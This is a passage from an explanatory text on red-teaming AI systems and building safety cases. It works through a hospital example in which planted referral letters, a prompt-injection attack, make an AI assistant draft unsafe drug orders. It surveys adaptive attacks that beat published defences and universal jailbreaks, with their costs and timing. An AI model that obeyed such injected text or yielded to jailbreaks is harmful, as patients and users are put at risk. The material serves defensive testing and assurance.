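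Safeguards outside the model work best when ordinary software can measure what makes an output unsafe. Software can easily check a rate per kilogram, but detecting a letter that persuades the assistant to draft a normal dose of a drug the patient doesn't need is much harder. To address that hazard, the hospital may have to have a doctor choose the drug before seeing the assistant's draft, or stop using the assistant for such decisions.

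### When safety and security requirements conflict

The new requirement creates another hazard. Suppose an ambulance brings in an unconscious patient whom nobody has weighed, and the pump won't start a drug she needs immediately. The safeguard against planted letters would then harm a patient even though nobody had attacked her. Locked cockpit doors create the same problem. MITRE notes that traditional computer security often puts confidentiality and integrity ahead of availability. In medicine, availability is often extremely important because a patient can't be restarted like a computer.

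The IET recommends removing the source of such a conflict where practical. Emergency beds with built-in scales, for example, would provide a weight within seconds. Without them, the hospital needs an override. It could let two members of staff at the pump enter an estimated weight that expires after an hour and alerts a pharmacist. The override must not depend on anything the assistant writes, or someone could trigger it by planting a letter that describes a false emergency. The hospital should also count how often staff use the override, because using it for convenience gradually removes the safeguard.

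An attacker might also exploit the refusals. The IET warns that attackers can trigger a fail-safe response to stop a system from working. An outsider who can't cause an overdose might send hundreds of letters to produce refused orders and delay treatment. The hospital therefore needs a quick way for a doctor to enter a new order by hand when the pump refuses one.

The conflict between fast patching and careful testing also affects the pump, which may need recertification after a change to its software. Suppose that installing a patch immediately carries a 1% chance of introducing a dangerous fault, and that four weeks of testing would reduce this to 0.1%. Let a be the chance in any week that somebody uses the weakness to cause harm. If the fault and the attack would be equally bad, it is better to wait when

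4a < 1% − 0.1%,

which means when a is below about 0.23% a week.

These figures are invented, and a real hospital wouldn't know the exact value of *a*. It could still judge whether *a* is far below or far above 0.23%, as the managers of the chemical reactor could with their break-even rate. A temporary safeguard can also change the answer. If disconnecting the pumps from the network would stop nine attacks in ten, waiting would be better as long as *a* was below about 2.3% a week.

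The FDA calls such measures *compensating controls* and recommends considering them when manufacturers can't fully remove a weakness from devices already on the market. The IET adds that organisations should identify beforehand which events will put a safety system into a reduced mode and which will return it to normal. Otherwise staff may argue during an attack about whether to disconnect the pumps.

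Designers can make this conflict less frequent by keeping the weight check in a small program separate from the assistant, much as Silverfish's red team wanted weapon control kept apart from the sensor software. The hospital could then update the assistant often without changing the weight check, but it would still have to confirm that each update hadn't given the assistant a new way to change weights or limits.

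Some conflicts will remain, and somebody has to decide how much of each risk to accept. According to the IET, the organisation responsible for safety and the relevant regulator must both be satisfied with the justification for a trade-off. The IET also acknowledges there are no generally recognised criteria for how effective security measures must be. Two careful hospitals could therefore choose different rules for the emergency override. Each should record its reasons so a later analyst can reopen the decision if, for example, staff start using the override every day.

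### Retesting the repair and keeping the attacks

The hospital should test the new safeguard directly and then look for ways around it. Sending the same 200 letters again would mostly test the assistant and the pharmacist, because only three orders reached the pump the first time. Even if nobody had changed the pump and each letter still had a one in 200 chance of causing an unsafe infusion, about 37% of such runs would produce none.

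| Retest | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Send orders straight to the pump controller, just inside and just outside the range, for patients of several weights | The controller accepts every order inside the range and refuses every order outside it |
| Resend the successful letter, with the pharmacist under instructions to approve the altered order | The pump refuses the order |
| Let the red team write new letters that try to change the recorded weight, change the pump's limits or trigger the override | No letter changes a weight or a limit, or starts an override |
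| Process past genuine orders, with the patients' names removed | The pump refuses no order that clinicians consider correct |
| Simulate an emergency patient with no recorded weight | Two members of staff can start the drug within one minute |

In the second test, the pharmacist approves the altered order so that it reaches the pump. The last two tests check whether the repair would harm patients when nobody is attacking. If the pump refuses correct orders, the hospital may need to adjust the range or add an exception for particular treatments, and then repeat the other tests.

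The hospital should also keep the successful attacks as *regression tests*, which check whether a change has brought back an old fault. Zhou recommends letting testers search freely for attacks first, then turning some of the successful ones into reproducible tests. Engineers should run these whenever the model, its prompts, the way it retrieves documents or the document collection changes significantly. A supplier may update a model without any visible change to the hospital's own software, so the hospital needs to know when that happens.

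All 24 letters that altered a draft are worth keeping, including those that the pharmacist or the pump stopped, because a later change could weaken either safeguard. For each letter, the hospital should store the invented patient's record, the requirement under test and the condition for passing. Zhou compares results with constraints, so the hospital could check that the rate in a new draft agrees with the prescribing guide instead of requiring the draft to match an old one word for word. It should send each letter several times, because the same text may alter a language model's output one time and not the next.

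A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful over time, because developers may adjust a filter until it recognises all 24 letters but still misses a reworded one. Zhou therefore recommends periodically adding newly discovered attacks. The hospital could also keep a few successful letters secret from the developers and use them only for testing. The tests that send orders straight to the pump controller should stay useful for longer, because they don't depend on a letter's wording.

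## What does it prove when the attacks fail?

Suppose the hospital installs the new weight limit, and the red team sends another 300 planted letters through the whole system. This time no pump runs at an unsafe rate. That could be luck, so the hospital needs to know how high the attack's success rate could still be.

### What a clean result rules out

If every letter independently has the same chance p of causing an unsafe infusion, the chance that all n letters fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. This leaves an upper bound of

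p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 letters, the bound is about 1%. The true rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate as high as 1%.

If each letter has probability p of succeeding, an attacker who sends k letters succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1% and the attacker sends 100 letters, that probability is 63%. To show that an attacker who sends 100 letters has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, the hospital would need to test about 5,800 letters and have every one fail. In general, a defender who wants this much assurance has to test about 58 times as many letters as the attacker can send.

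A clean result can be strong or almost worthless evidence, depending on how rare the harm is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a system with a given weakness would pass without a single failure:

| True success rate of attacks | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |
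| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | Almost never |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

The largest of the eight public AI test suites that Kaur reviews has 2,100 items. It would almost certainly expose a weakness that appears once in 100 attempts, but it would usually miss one that appears once in 10,000.

The hospital must also choose the number of letters in advance. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) makes this a condition of the bound. A system with a 1% weakness passes a 300-letter test about one time in 20. If engineers ran the test 20 times without changing anything important and reported only the best run, the system would have almost a two in three chance of a clean report.

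Software can also make a clean result look more certain than it is. Some programs estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test results. If every attack failed, every resample contains only failures, so the program reports a range from zero to zero for the attack success rate. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that such a range isn't evidence of zero uncertainty.

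### Why real attacks are not a random sample

The formulas assume that attempts are independent and representative of what a real attacker would do. Neither is usually true.

Testers often write many variations on a few ideas. Suppose the 300 letters come from 30 templates with ten letters each. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of letters by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of letters per template and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1, the 300 letters are worth about 158 independent ones and the bound rises to 1.9%. If every letter from a template gives the same result, they are worth only 30 and the bound is 9.5%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but similar letters always make a clean result weaker evidence.

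The correction doesn't help with kinds of letters that nobody tested. Kaur points out that a clean result places no limit on harm in real use unless there is reason to think the test resembles real use. Such a reason is hard to find for attacks, because there seems to be no large public collection of real attack traffic.

Real attackers also learn from each attempt. If an expert sends 100 letters and revises each one after seeing the result of the last, both Kaur and *Cortex* count the whole campaign as one trial. One failed campaign gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that a campaign succeeds, which rules out very little. Even ten failed campaigns by separate teams would leave a bound of 26%.

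*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 AI models. They used *prompt injection*, the technique behind the hospital's planted letters. Only 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, but attackers still beat it on 13 of the 37 tasks. When the researchers reran successful attacks against the Claude and GPT models they had come from, at least half worked again. The 0.5% therefore describes how often attempts succeed while attackers are still searching for an attack that works. Once they have found one and can reuse or share it, the next attempt is far more likely to succeed.

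Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, and one family of nearly identical attacks worked on 21 of the competition's 41 tasks. The participants had an advantage over most real attackers because they could see the conversation that led up to the attack. But they were limited to a single turn, so they couldn't build up an attack over several exchanges.

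Finally, attackers can choose the weakest part of a system. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a standard attacker faced a standard defender 50 times in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker won more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and never in three. An average over all 21 would understate the risk, because a real attacker would choose one of the seven. The three scenarios where the attacker never won may still be unsafe, since 50 failures are consistent with a true success rate of almost 6%.

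### Defences that passed fixed tests and then failed

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. An *adaptive* attacker studies how the defence responds and changes the attack to get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to make a model give help it should refuse. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. One defence let through 2% of attacks in a fixed test and 96% of adaptive attacks. The most resistant of four filters let through 71%.

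On a subset of these tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time. This comparison favours the humans, because more than 500 people took part and only one had to find a way through. Still, a defence that has survived only automated attacks hasn't been tested against the strongest attackers available. Nasr and colleagues also assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence would hold at all. Their results don't show how many real attackers could match that effort.

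Another study found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful attack of each kind against each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, and on another the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Three of the defences that did best in the fixed tests let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues had beaten the same three at rates of 71% to 96%. The studies used different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but there is clearly no single standard for testing against adaptive attacks.

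The pattern also holds for more recent models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests with four families of automated attack. Both models resisted most attacks, including nearly all those that disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the attacks that succeeded were adaptive.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive AI attacker to try to extract secrets from nine differently defended systems. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Because the attacker built later attacks on earlier ones, the formula's bound of 0.02% for 15,000 attacks does not apply. The better reason for confidence is that an engineer can read the filter's code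 and work out what it would miss, as with the hospital's pump controller.

Adaptive tests don't measure how often a system fails in normal use either. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing program that follows up on the weaknesses it finds. The program found more failures than a fixed list of prompts on every model where the comparison was possible. But it deliberately makes more attempts where a model is weak, so its failure rate reflects its search strategy rather than the model's everyday behaviour.

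### Measuring how hard the attack was

If a determined attacker is likely to succeed eventually, it makes sense to measure how much work success takes. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two AI systems released six months apart. Experts took ten minutes to find a *universal jailbreak* (one that works across a range of harmful requests) for biological misuse questions in one system, and more than seven hours in the other. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a pass-or-fail result would not have shown this fortyfold improvement.

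A related measure is how much an attacker must spend to succeed. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the first success costs c/p on average. If a hospital has shown that p is at most 1%, it can estimate that an attacker who spends $10 on each letter will spend at least $1,000 on average to succeed once, which may deter a prankster but not a blackmailer.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated such costs for four AI models. They combined known jailbreak techniques at random and counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They then had experts choose the combinations.

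| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

For Gemini, the success rate rose from 1.8% to 46% when experts chose the combinations. A cost estimate based on random search can therefore be far too high for a skilled attacker. The $14,000 figure also depends on the method, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the leaderboard, acknowledges in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that its figure is "not a certificate of safety".

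The same model can do much worse against better-informed attackers. According to the security vendor Penligent, which summarises OpenAI's documentation, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of tests on GPT-5.6 up to its launch. AISI developed some of them within hours, using extensive but partial knowledge of the system. OpenAI may have fixed some of these weaknesses before FAR.AI ran its tests, but the results could also differ because the attackers were different.

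A good test therefore reports how much the attackers knew about the defence. In one case, Nasr and colleagues found that their search beat a defence 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its published design. Planners should usually assume the better-informed attacker, because designs leak and former employees remember them.

The remaining measure is *coverage*, the share of the threat scenarios from the hazard analysis that the red team tried. If the hospital has 12 scenarios and the team tested only planted letters, it may have covered one of the 12, however many letters it sent. The report should list the other 11 as untested so that readers don't assume they passed. UK AISI found that an AI system could be well defended against biological misuse and much easier to jailbreak for other requests, so a result in one category is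 weak evidence about another.

### Fitting the result into an assurance case

Failed attacks are only one kind of evidence in a safety case. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) describes the security equivalent, the security assurance case, which ISO/SAE 21434 requires from carmakers. Both kinds of case contain claims about the system, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. They must also define what counts as "acceptably" safe or secure, because companies may have different standards.

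For the infusion pumps, the hospital might make this claim:

> An outsider who can send up to 1,000 referral letters, but has no login and no help from staff, cannot make a pump start this drug at a rate outside 0.05 to 0.15 milligrams per kilogram per hour.

The argument is that every order passes through the pump controller, the controller refuses any rate outside the range, and letters can't change the recorded weight or the limits. The evidence includes tests of the controller, a review of what the assistant has permission to change, and the log of the red team's failed attacks. If the log were the only evidence, the hospital would need about 58,000 independent test letters, with no successful attack, to show that a capable attacker sending 1,000 letters had at most a 5% chance of succeeding.

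Next, the hospital should look for *defeaters*, which are doubts that would undermine the case if they turned out to be true.

One defeater is that the red team was too weak to find anything. Suppose that a team breaks 90% of badly defended systems and 10% of well-defended ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is badly defended fall by a factor of

(1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 9.

A hospital that had thought the two possibilities equally likely would now put the chance of a bad defence at 10%. Kaur calculates that testers would need about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list to learn as much about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. But if the team also breaks 85% of well-defended systems, its failure changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5, because a team that rarely fails against any system could have failed this time by chance.

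The hospital can estimate the 90% by giving the team a copy of the system with a known weakness, such as the old fixed limit, without telling them about the weakness. Kaur calls this a positive control and finds that AI laboratories often build such comparison models but almost never report how often their testers' attacks on them succeed. The figure for well-defended systems is harder to estimate because someone first has to establish that a system is well defended.

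The test may also have missed a success. If the monitor detects an unsafe infusion with probability s, the analyst has to divide the upper bound by s. If the monitor detects half of them, the hospital's bound doubles from 1% to 2%. Nasr and colleagues found that AI models used as judges can be unreliable, so they checked their successful attacks by hand. A hospital with no recorded successes should check a sample of the attacks recorded as failures, and also start a few unsafe infusions into a beaker to confirm that the monitor detects them.

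A narrow scope is another defeater. The claim covers only outsiders who send letters, not a nurse with a grudge or an intruder on the ward network. This is acceptable as long as the hospital has separate claims for those attackers and nobody reads this one as "the pumps are secure".

The system may also have changed since the test. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The jailbreak is evidence about a version that users never received, and the updates alone don't show whether the final version was stronger.

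### Can failed attacks support a safety claim at all?

Nasr and colleagues write that "empirical evaluations cannot prove that a defense is robust", and that the most evaluators can do is try hard to break a defence and fail. Their logic is hard to fault for a claim such as "no letter can make the assistant change a dose". Testers could refute that claim with one successful letter but could not prove it with any number of failed ones, because it covers every letter anyone could write.

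Kaur accepts many of the criticisms of AI safety tests but disagrees that the tests are close to worthless. Testers can support a narrower claim if they state the rate, the kind of attack and the number of attempts. For example, if 520 independent attempts all fail, the odds shift by more than ten to one in favour of a harm rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1%. But even 100,000 failed attempts would shift the odds by less than a factor of two in favour of a rate of one in 200,000 over one in 100,000. For catastrophic harms that rare, Kaur wants developers to stop asking for larger tests and find other kinds of evidence.

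Much of the disagreement disappears when the claim is specific. The hospital can prove part of its case by testing. If the pump accepts weights from 2 to 200 kilograms and rates up to 20 milligrams an hour, both in steps of 0.1, there are about 396,000 combinations. A program can try them all and check that the controller refuses each one outside the range. If the controller's answer depends on nothing else, an attacker has no untested combination left to find. The hospital can't do this for the assistant, because nobody can list every possible letter.

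Failed attacks can still support a statistical claim about the assistant, such as "fewer than 1% of letters written by this procedure alter a draft". That helps compare two versions of the assistant, but a criminal won't follow the procedure. The hospital would rather know whether a skilled outsider with a month to spare would fail. To judge that, it has to rely on a few serious red-team campaigns, what it knows about the teams' abilities, and judgement about how real attackers differ from those teams. This evidence can justify a decision without being proof. Similarly, force-on-force exercises at nuclear plants test the guards against a stated adversary but don't show what a larger force could do.

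The sceptics are right to insist on careful wording. A claim about a specific adversary is only as useful as the description of that adversary is accurate, and managers who see "no successful attacks" in a summary may never read the conditions attached to that result.

### When a test expires

Test results describe one version of a system and the attackers of one period. Different kinds of evidence therefore expire for different reasons:

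| Evidence | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|
| Every combination tried on the pump controller | A change to the controller's software, the permitted range or the way staff enter weights |
| Planted letters sent through the assistant | A new model, new prompts or a change in the documents that the assistant can read |
| A failed red-team campaign | Any of these changes, a newly published attack method, or new access for outsiders |

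The controller evidence could remain valid for years, but the results for the assistant may hold only until the supplier's next update, even a modest one. Claude Fable 5, for example, already has a successor, Fable 5.1, and *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates the two as separate models.

Evidence also becomes outdated even when the system stays the same, because attackers find new methods. Partly for this reason, Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter with new tasks and current models.

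No standard interval would suit every system, but the hospital can give each test result an expiry date and list the events that would make it expire sooner. The date matters because the hospital may not hear about a new attack method. Someone also has to watch for the listed events. Mohamad found that companies mostly leave security evidence to individual teams, without a framework for the whole organisation. In a hospital run that way, the staff who install a new version of the assistant might not know that the pump team's safety case depends on tests of the old one.

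## How far does the workflow carry over to general-purpose AI models?

The hospital could list its hazards because it knew what its assistant was for. The company that trained the underlying language model has no single use to work from, because it sells the same model to a bank, a games studio and millions of individuals. It also has no control over its customers' equipment or staff, such as the hospital's pumps and pharmacists. The developer can still follow the six-step cycle, but it has to decide which hazards it can take responsibility for, and the adversary is often one of its own users.

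### Hazards without a fixed use

The hospital can control the hazard of an unsafe infusion rate by adding a weight limit to the pump. The developer can't add that limit. It can make the model less likely to obey planted letters, but may not know that the hospital's drafts control infusions.

Whoever builds the product therefore has to remain responsible for such hazards. But they need facts that only the model's developer has, such as how often planted text succeeds and when the model will next change. Bengio and colleagues report that developers, cloud providers and hosting platforms share limited information with one another, making it hard to tell which risks matter most.

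Other harms don't depend on a particular product. A user can ask the model directly for help with malicious software, a fraud or a weapon. The model may be working perfectly when it helps, and the victims may never have used it. The developer can't control whether the attack succeeds, but it can influence what the model gives the user. The hazard is therefore that the model substantially helps someone trying to cause serious harm.

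### PHASE: adapting STPA to AI

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) examines how much STPA has to change for AI. The researchers applied it to three systems and turned what they learned into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

| System | Type of model | Who or what makes the final decision | Some of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies | Linear regression, a simple statistical formula | A clinician | Death or injury, lost privacy, damage to a doctor's reputation |
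| Insulin doses from an artificial pancreas | Reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards | The algorithm | Death or injury, less comfort and autonomy, lost money |
| Images for video storyboards | A text-to-image generator | An artist | Less creativity and diversity, poor quality |

All four steps of STPA carried over, but the researchers had to reinterpret some of them. They broadened the list of losses to include social harms, such as the loss of diversity in images. They drew the system boundaries around processes, such as collecting data or building the model, instead of around the model. Developers choose the data and the design but told the researchers they had limited insight into what a model learns as a result.

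The image generator shows how to analyse a system with no fixed use. Rismani and colleagues drew the boundary of their analysis around making and publishing one kind of output, a storyboard. Within that boundary, the artist's prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish can all prevent the spread of false or harmful content. A boundary around "use of the demo" would have been too vague to tell which hazards people could control.

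The sepsis system shows that an AI model's place in the control structure can change even when the software stays the same. If doctors may ignore its alerts, the alerts are feedback and the doctors are in control. If the hospital requires doctors to act on every alert, the model is effectively controlling the doctors, and a false alarm is much harder to stop.

Identifying unsafe control actions needed the least adaptation. Some of these actions were malfunctions, such as a pump failing to release enough insulin. Others were poor design decisions, such as setting a filter threshold that lets harmful images through, or failures of coordination, such as developers receiving incomplete safety requirements shortly before a launch.

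In the last step, the researchers added scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a model can do before anyone adjusts the safeguards. They call these scenarios unique to AI, which seems too strong, because an update can also give ordinary software new functions. But a general-purpose model can gain abilities that nobody specified, so prompting analysts to look for them is useful.

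The case studies are good evidence that analysts can complete STPA on very different kinds of AI. They are weaker evidence that PHASE finds hazards other methods miss, because the lead author did all three analyses herself and didn't compare the results with those of another method. The work also required a lot of access. For the insulin system, she met two researchers every month for eight months, and for the image generator she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

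The case studies barely cover deliberate attacks. The storyboard analysis includes filters for harmful prompts, but its published examples involve badly chosen filter settings rather than a user who repeatedly tries to get past the filters. A developer worried about misuse therefore needs another method for analyzing such attacks.

### Naming the misuser and the requirement

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides safeguard evaluation into five steps: state the requirements, plan the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and judge whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The principles cover *misuse safeguards*, technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model.

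The institute suggests turning a company's policies into requirements. For example, a rule that users may not carry out malicious cyber attacks becomes a requirement that safeguards must prevent them from using the model to do so. The developer should also state its assumptions and which threat actors it has in mind. Otherwise nobody could test the requirement, because stopping a bored teenager takes very different safeguards from stopping a foreign intelligence service.

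*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the process for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help users cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The adversary is a *novice*, defined as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. This definition serves the same purpose as a nuclear plant's design basis threat. The developer wants to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, won't add more than a set amount of expected harm, which it could measure in deaths or dollars.

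The developer must also show that helping novices along one particular route is the only way the assistant could add that much harm. Clymer and colleagues support this claim with experts' assessments of the assistant's capabilities. If the experts are wrong and the assistant also gives trained specialists a great deal of help, the safety case fails even if the safeguards stop every novice.

The AI Security Institute's plan groups safeguards by what they do. *System safeguards* stop people who have access from getting harmful answers. In the example, these include training the assistant to refuse and filtering both requests and answers. *Access safeguards*, such as identity checks and account bans, keep people out. *Maintenance safeguards* keep the others effective, for example by paying people who report jailbreaks and updating the filters every 24 hours. The distinction helps the red team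 because a test of the filters can't show whether a banned user could open another account.

### Measuring an attacker's effort

In the example, specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. Each member of the red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer records how long this takes and grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected assistant would give. This produces a curve for each person showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time.

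Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so Clymer and colleagues measure them separately. The developer tells red-team members when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. The size of the penalty depends on how long another team takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts estimate the effect of illegal methods, which that team can't try.

The red team must be at least as good as the novices it represents. The hypothetical developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums when they succeed, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. This is stricter than the arrangement at American nuclear plants, where the industry manages the mock attackers. The developer doesn't train its safeguards on the red team's attacks, except through the same patching it uses after release, because the safeguards might then work well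 only against that team.

### Turning effort into expected harm

A red team might find that evading the safeguards takes several weeks, but this doesn't tell the developer whether to release the assistant. Clymer and colleagues use an *uplift model* to estimate how much harm the assistant would add. If a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage from a success, the expected harm in a year is

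R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here p(t) is the chance that somebody who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how much time different people are willing to spend. The integral is their average chance of success. The assistant's uplift is the expected harm with the assistant minus the expected harm without it.

Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. If some amount of work takes time τ with the unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards takes a further time e(τ), then

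p_safeguarded(τ + e(τ)) = p_unprotected(τ).

Suppose that ten novices a year try to cause some kind of harm and that each success causes $50 million of damage. Half of them give up after 60 days and half after 180. The red team finds that each day of useful help costs two extra days of evading safeguards, so 60 days with the safeguarded assistant are worth 20 with the unprotected one. All of the figures in this table are invented:

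| | Success within 60 days | Success within 180 days | Average | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 2% | 1.5% | $7.5 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 4% | 12% | 8% | $40 million |
| Safeguarded assistant | 1% | 4% | 2.5% | $12.5 million |

The safeguards reduce the uplift from $32.5 million to $5 million a year. If the developer has set its limit at $6 million, it can release the assistant.

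In the risk model, each attempt adds $0.5 million of expected harm, so more than 12 attempts a year would put the assistant over the limit. The developer assumed ten, but as with the chemical reactor, nobody can measure that rate reliably. A red team can estimate the extra days with some confidence, but the decision depends just as much on experts' guesses about how many attempts people will make.

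The other assumptions can fail too. In the model, time is the only obstacle that the assistant helps people overcome, and attempts are independent. But one person can post a jailbreak online and save everyone else the work. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is generally more useful than having no model. That is reasonable if the developer reports the result as a range and shows which assumptions could change the decision, because a single figure of $5 million would look far more certain than it is.

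### What happens after release

Many more people can look for weaknesses once an assistant is public, so the hypothetical developer keeps its red team working. The team sometimes spends months on one approach, and it can search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. If the model predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

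Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak to check whether a month is fast enough. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because novices still needed time to finish their attempts. The simulation assumes that publicity about the jailbreak doesn't attract more people. If it did, the developer would have less time.

This reasoning works best for harms that take a long time and many requests. If a user could cause serious damage within days, a monthly deadline would be useless. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem. Their safety case also covers only assistants that the developer runs on its own computers. When a company publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy, and the company can't ban users or patch every copy. It would have to do much more of its analysis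 of likely attackers before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) addresses that kind of analysis.

Finally, somebody has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. The AI Security Institute recommends writing down the justification, asking outsiders to criticise it, and possibly publishing a redacted version. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute also describes arguments that don't rely on safeguards. A developer might show that its model isn't capable enough to create an unacceptable risk, or it might help society withstand misuse, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure against cyber attacks.

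### What the law now requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this work compulsory. Under Article 55, companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced ones, must evaluate them, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. They must also assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, it covers evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, information security and incident reporting.

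Unlike the Act's rules for high-risk systems, these duties already apply. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The office can demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the amending regulation that delayed the high-risk rules did not change these powers.

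The EU AI Office plans to begin with technical discussions with companies rather than fines. The European Commission calls these discussions its "first tool of choice" and has held them since 2025. The office may also lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

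California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers both the Californian and European rules. Neither law specifies how much expected harm is acceptable, so a company using the uplift model would have to choose its own limit.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Developers make most of these decisions under *frontier safety frameworks*, documents that describe how they will manage the risks of more capable models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The frameworks generally follow an if-then rule. If a model reaches a certain capability, such as substantially helping a novice make a weapon, the developer must add certain safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the policies also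 share an intention to test models in ways that don't underestimate their abilities. This is essential because a weak test could make a dangerous model appear to be below the threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. The company won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

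OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, have now reached both thresholds. OpenAI rates them Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks, according to EconoTimes. GPT-6.2 Astra is publicly available, so a Critical rating doesn't by itself keep a model from users. Release depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, which red-team evidence is supposed to help determine.

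OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company now makes that judgement. A model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. The company is still working towards full safety cases. EconoTimes reports that outside parties test its most capable models and their protections against misuse, and that the company acknowledges its stronger evidence requirements slow releases. OpenAI held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when they needed more time to meet its standards. These delays are better evidence of a working review than a written promise, although OpenAI still sets the standard, judges the evidence and profits from the release.

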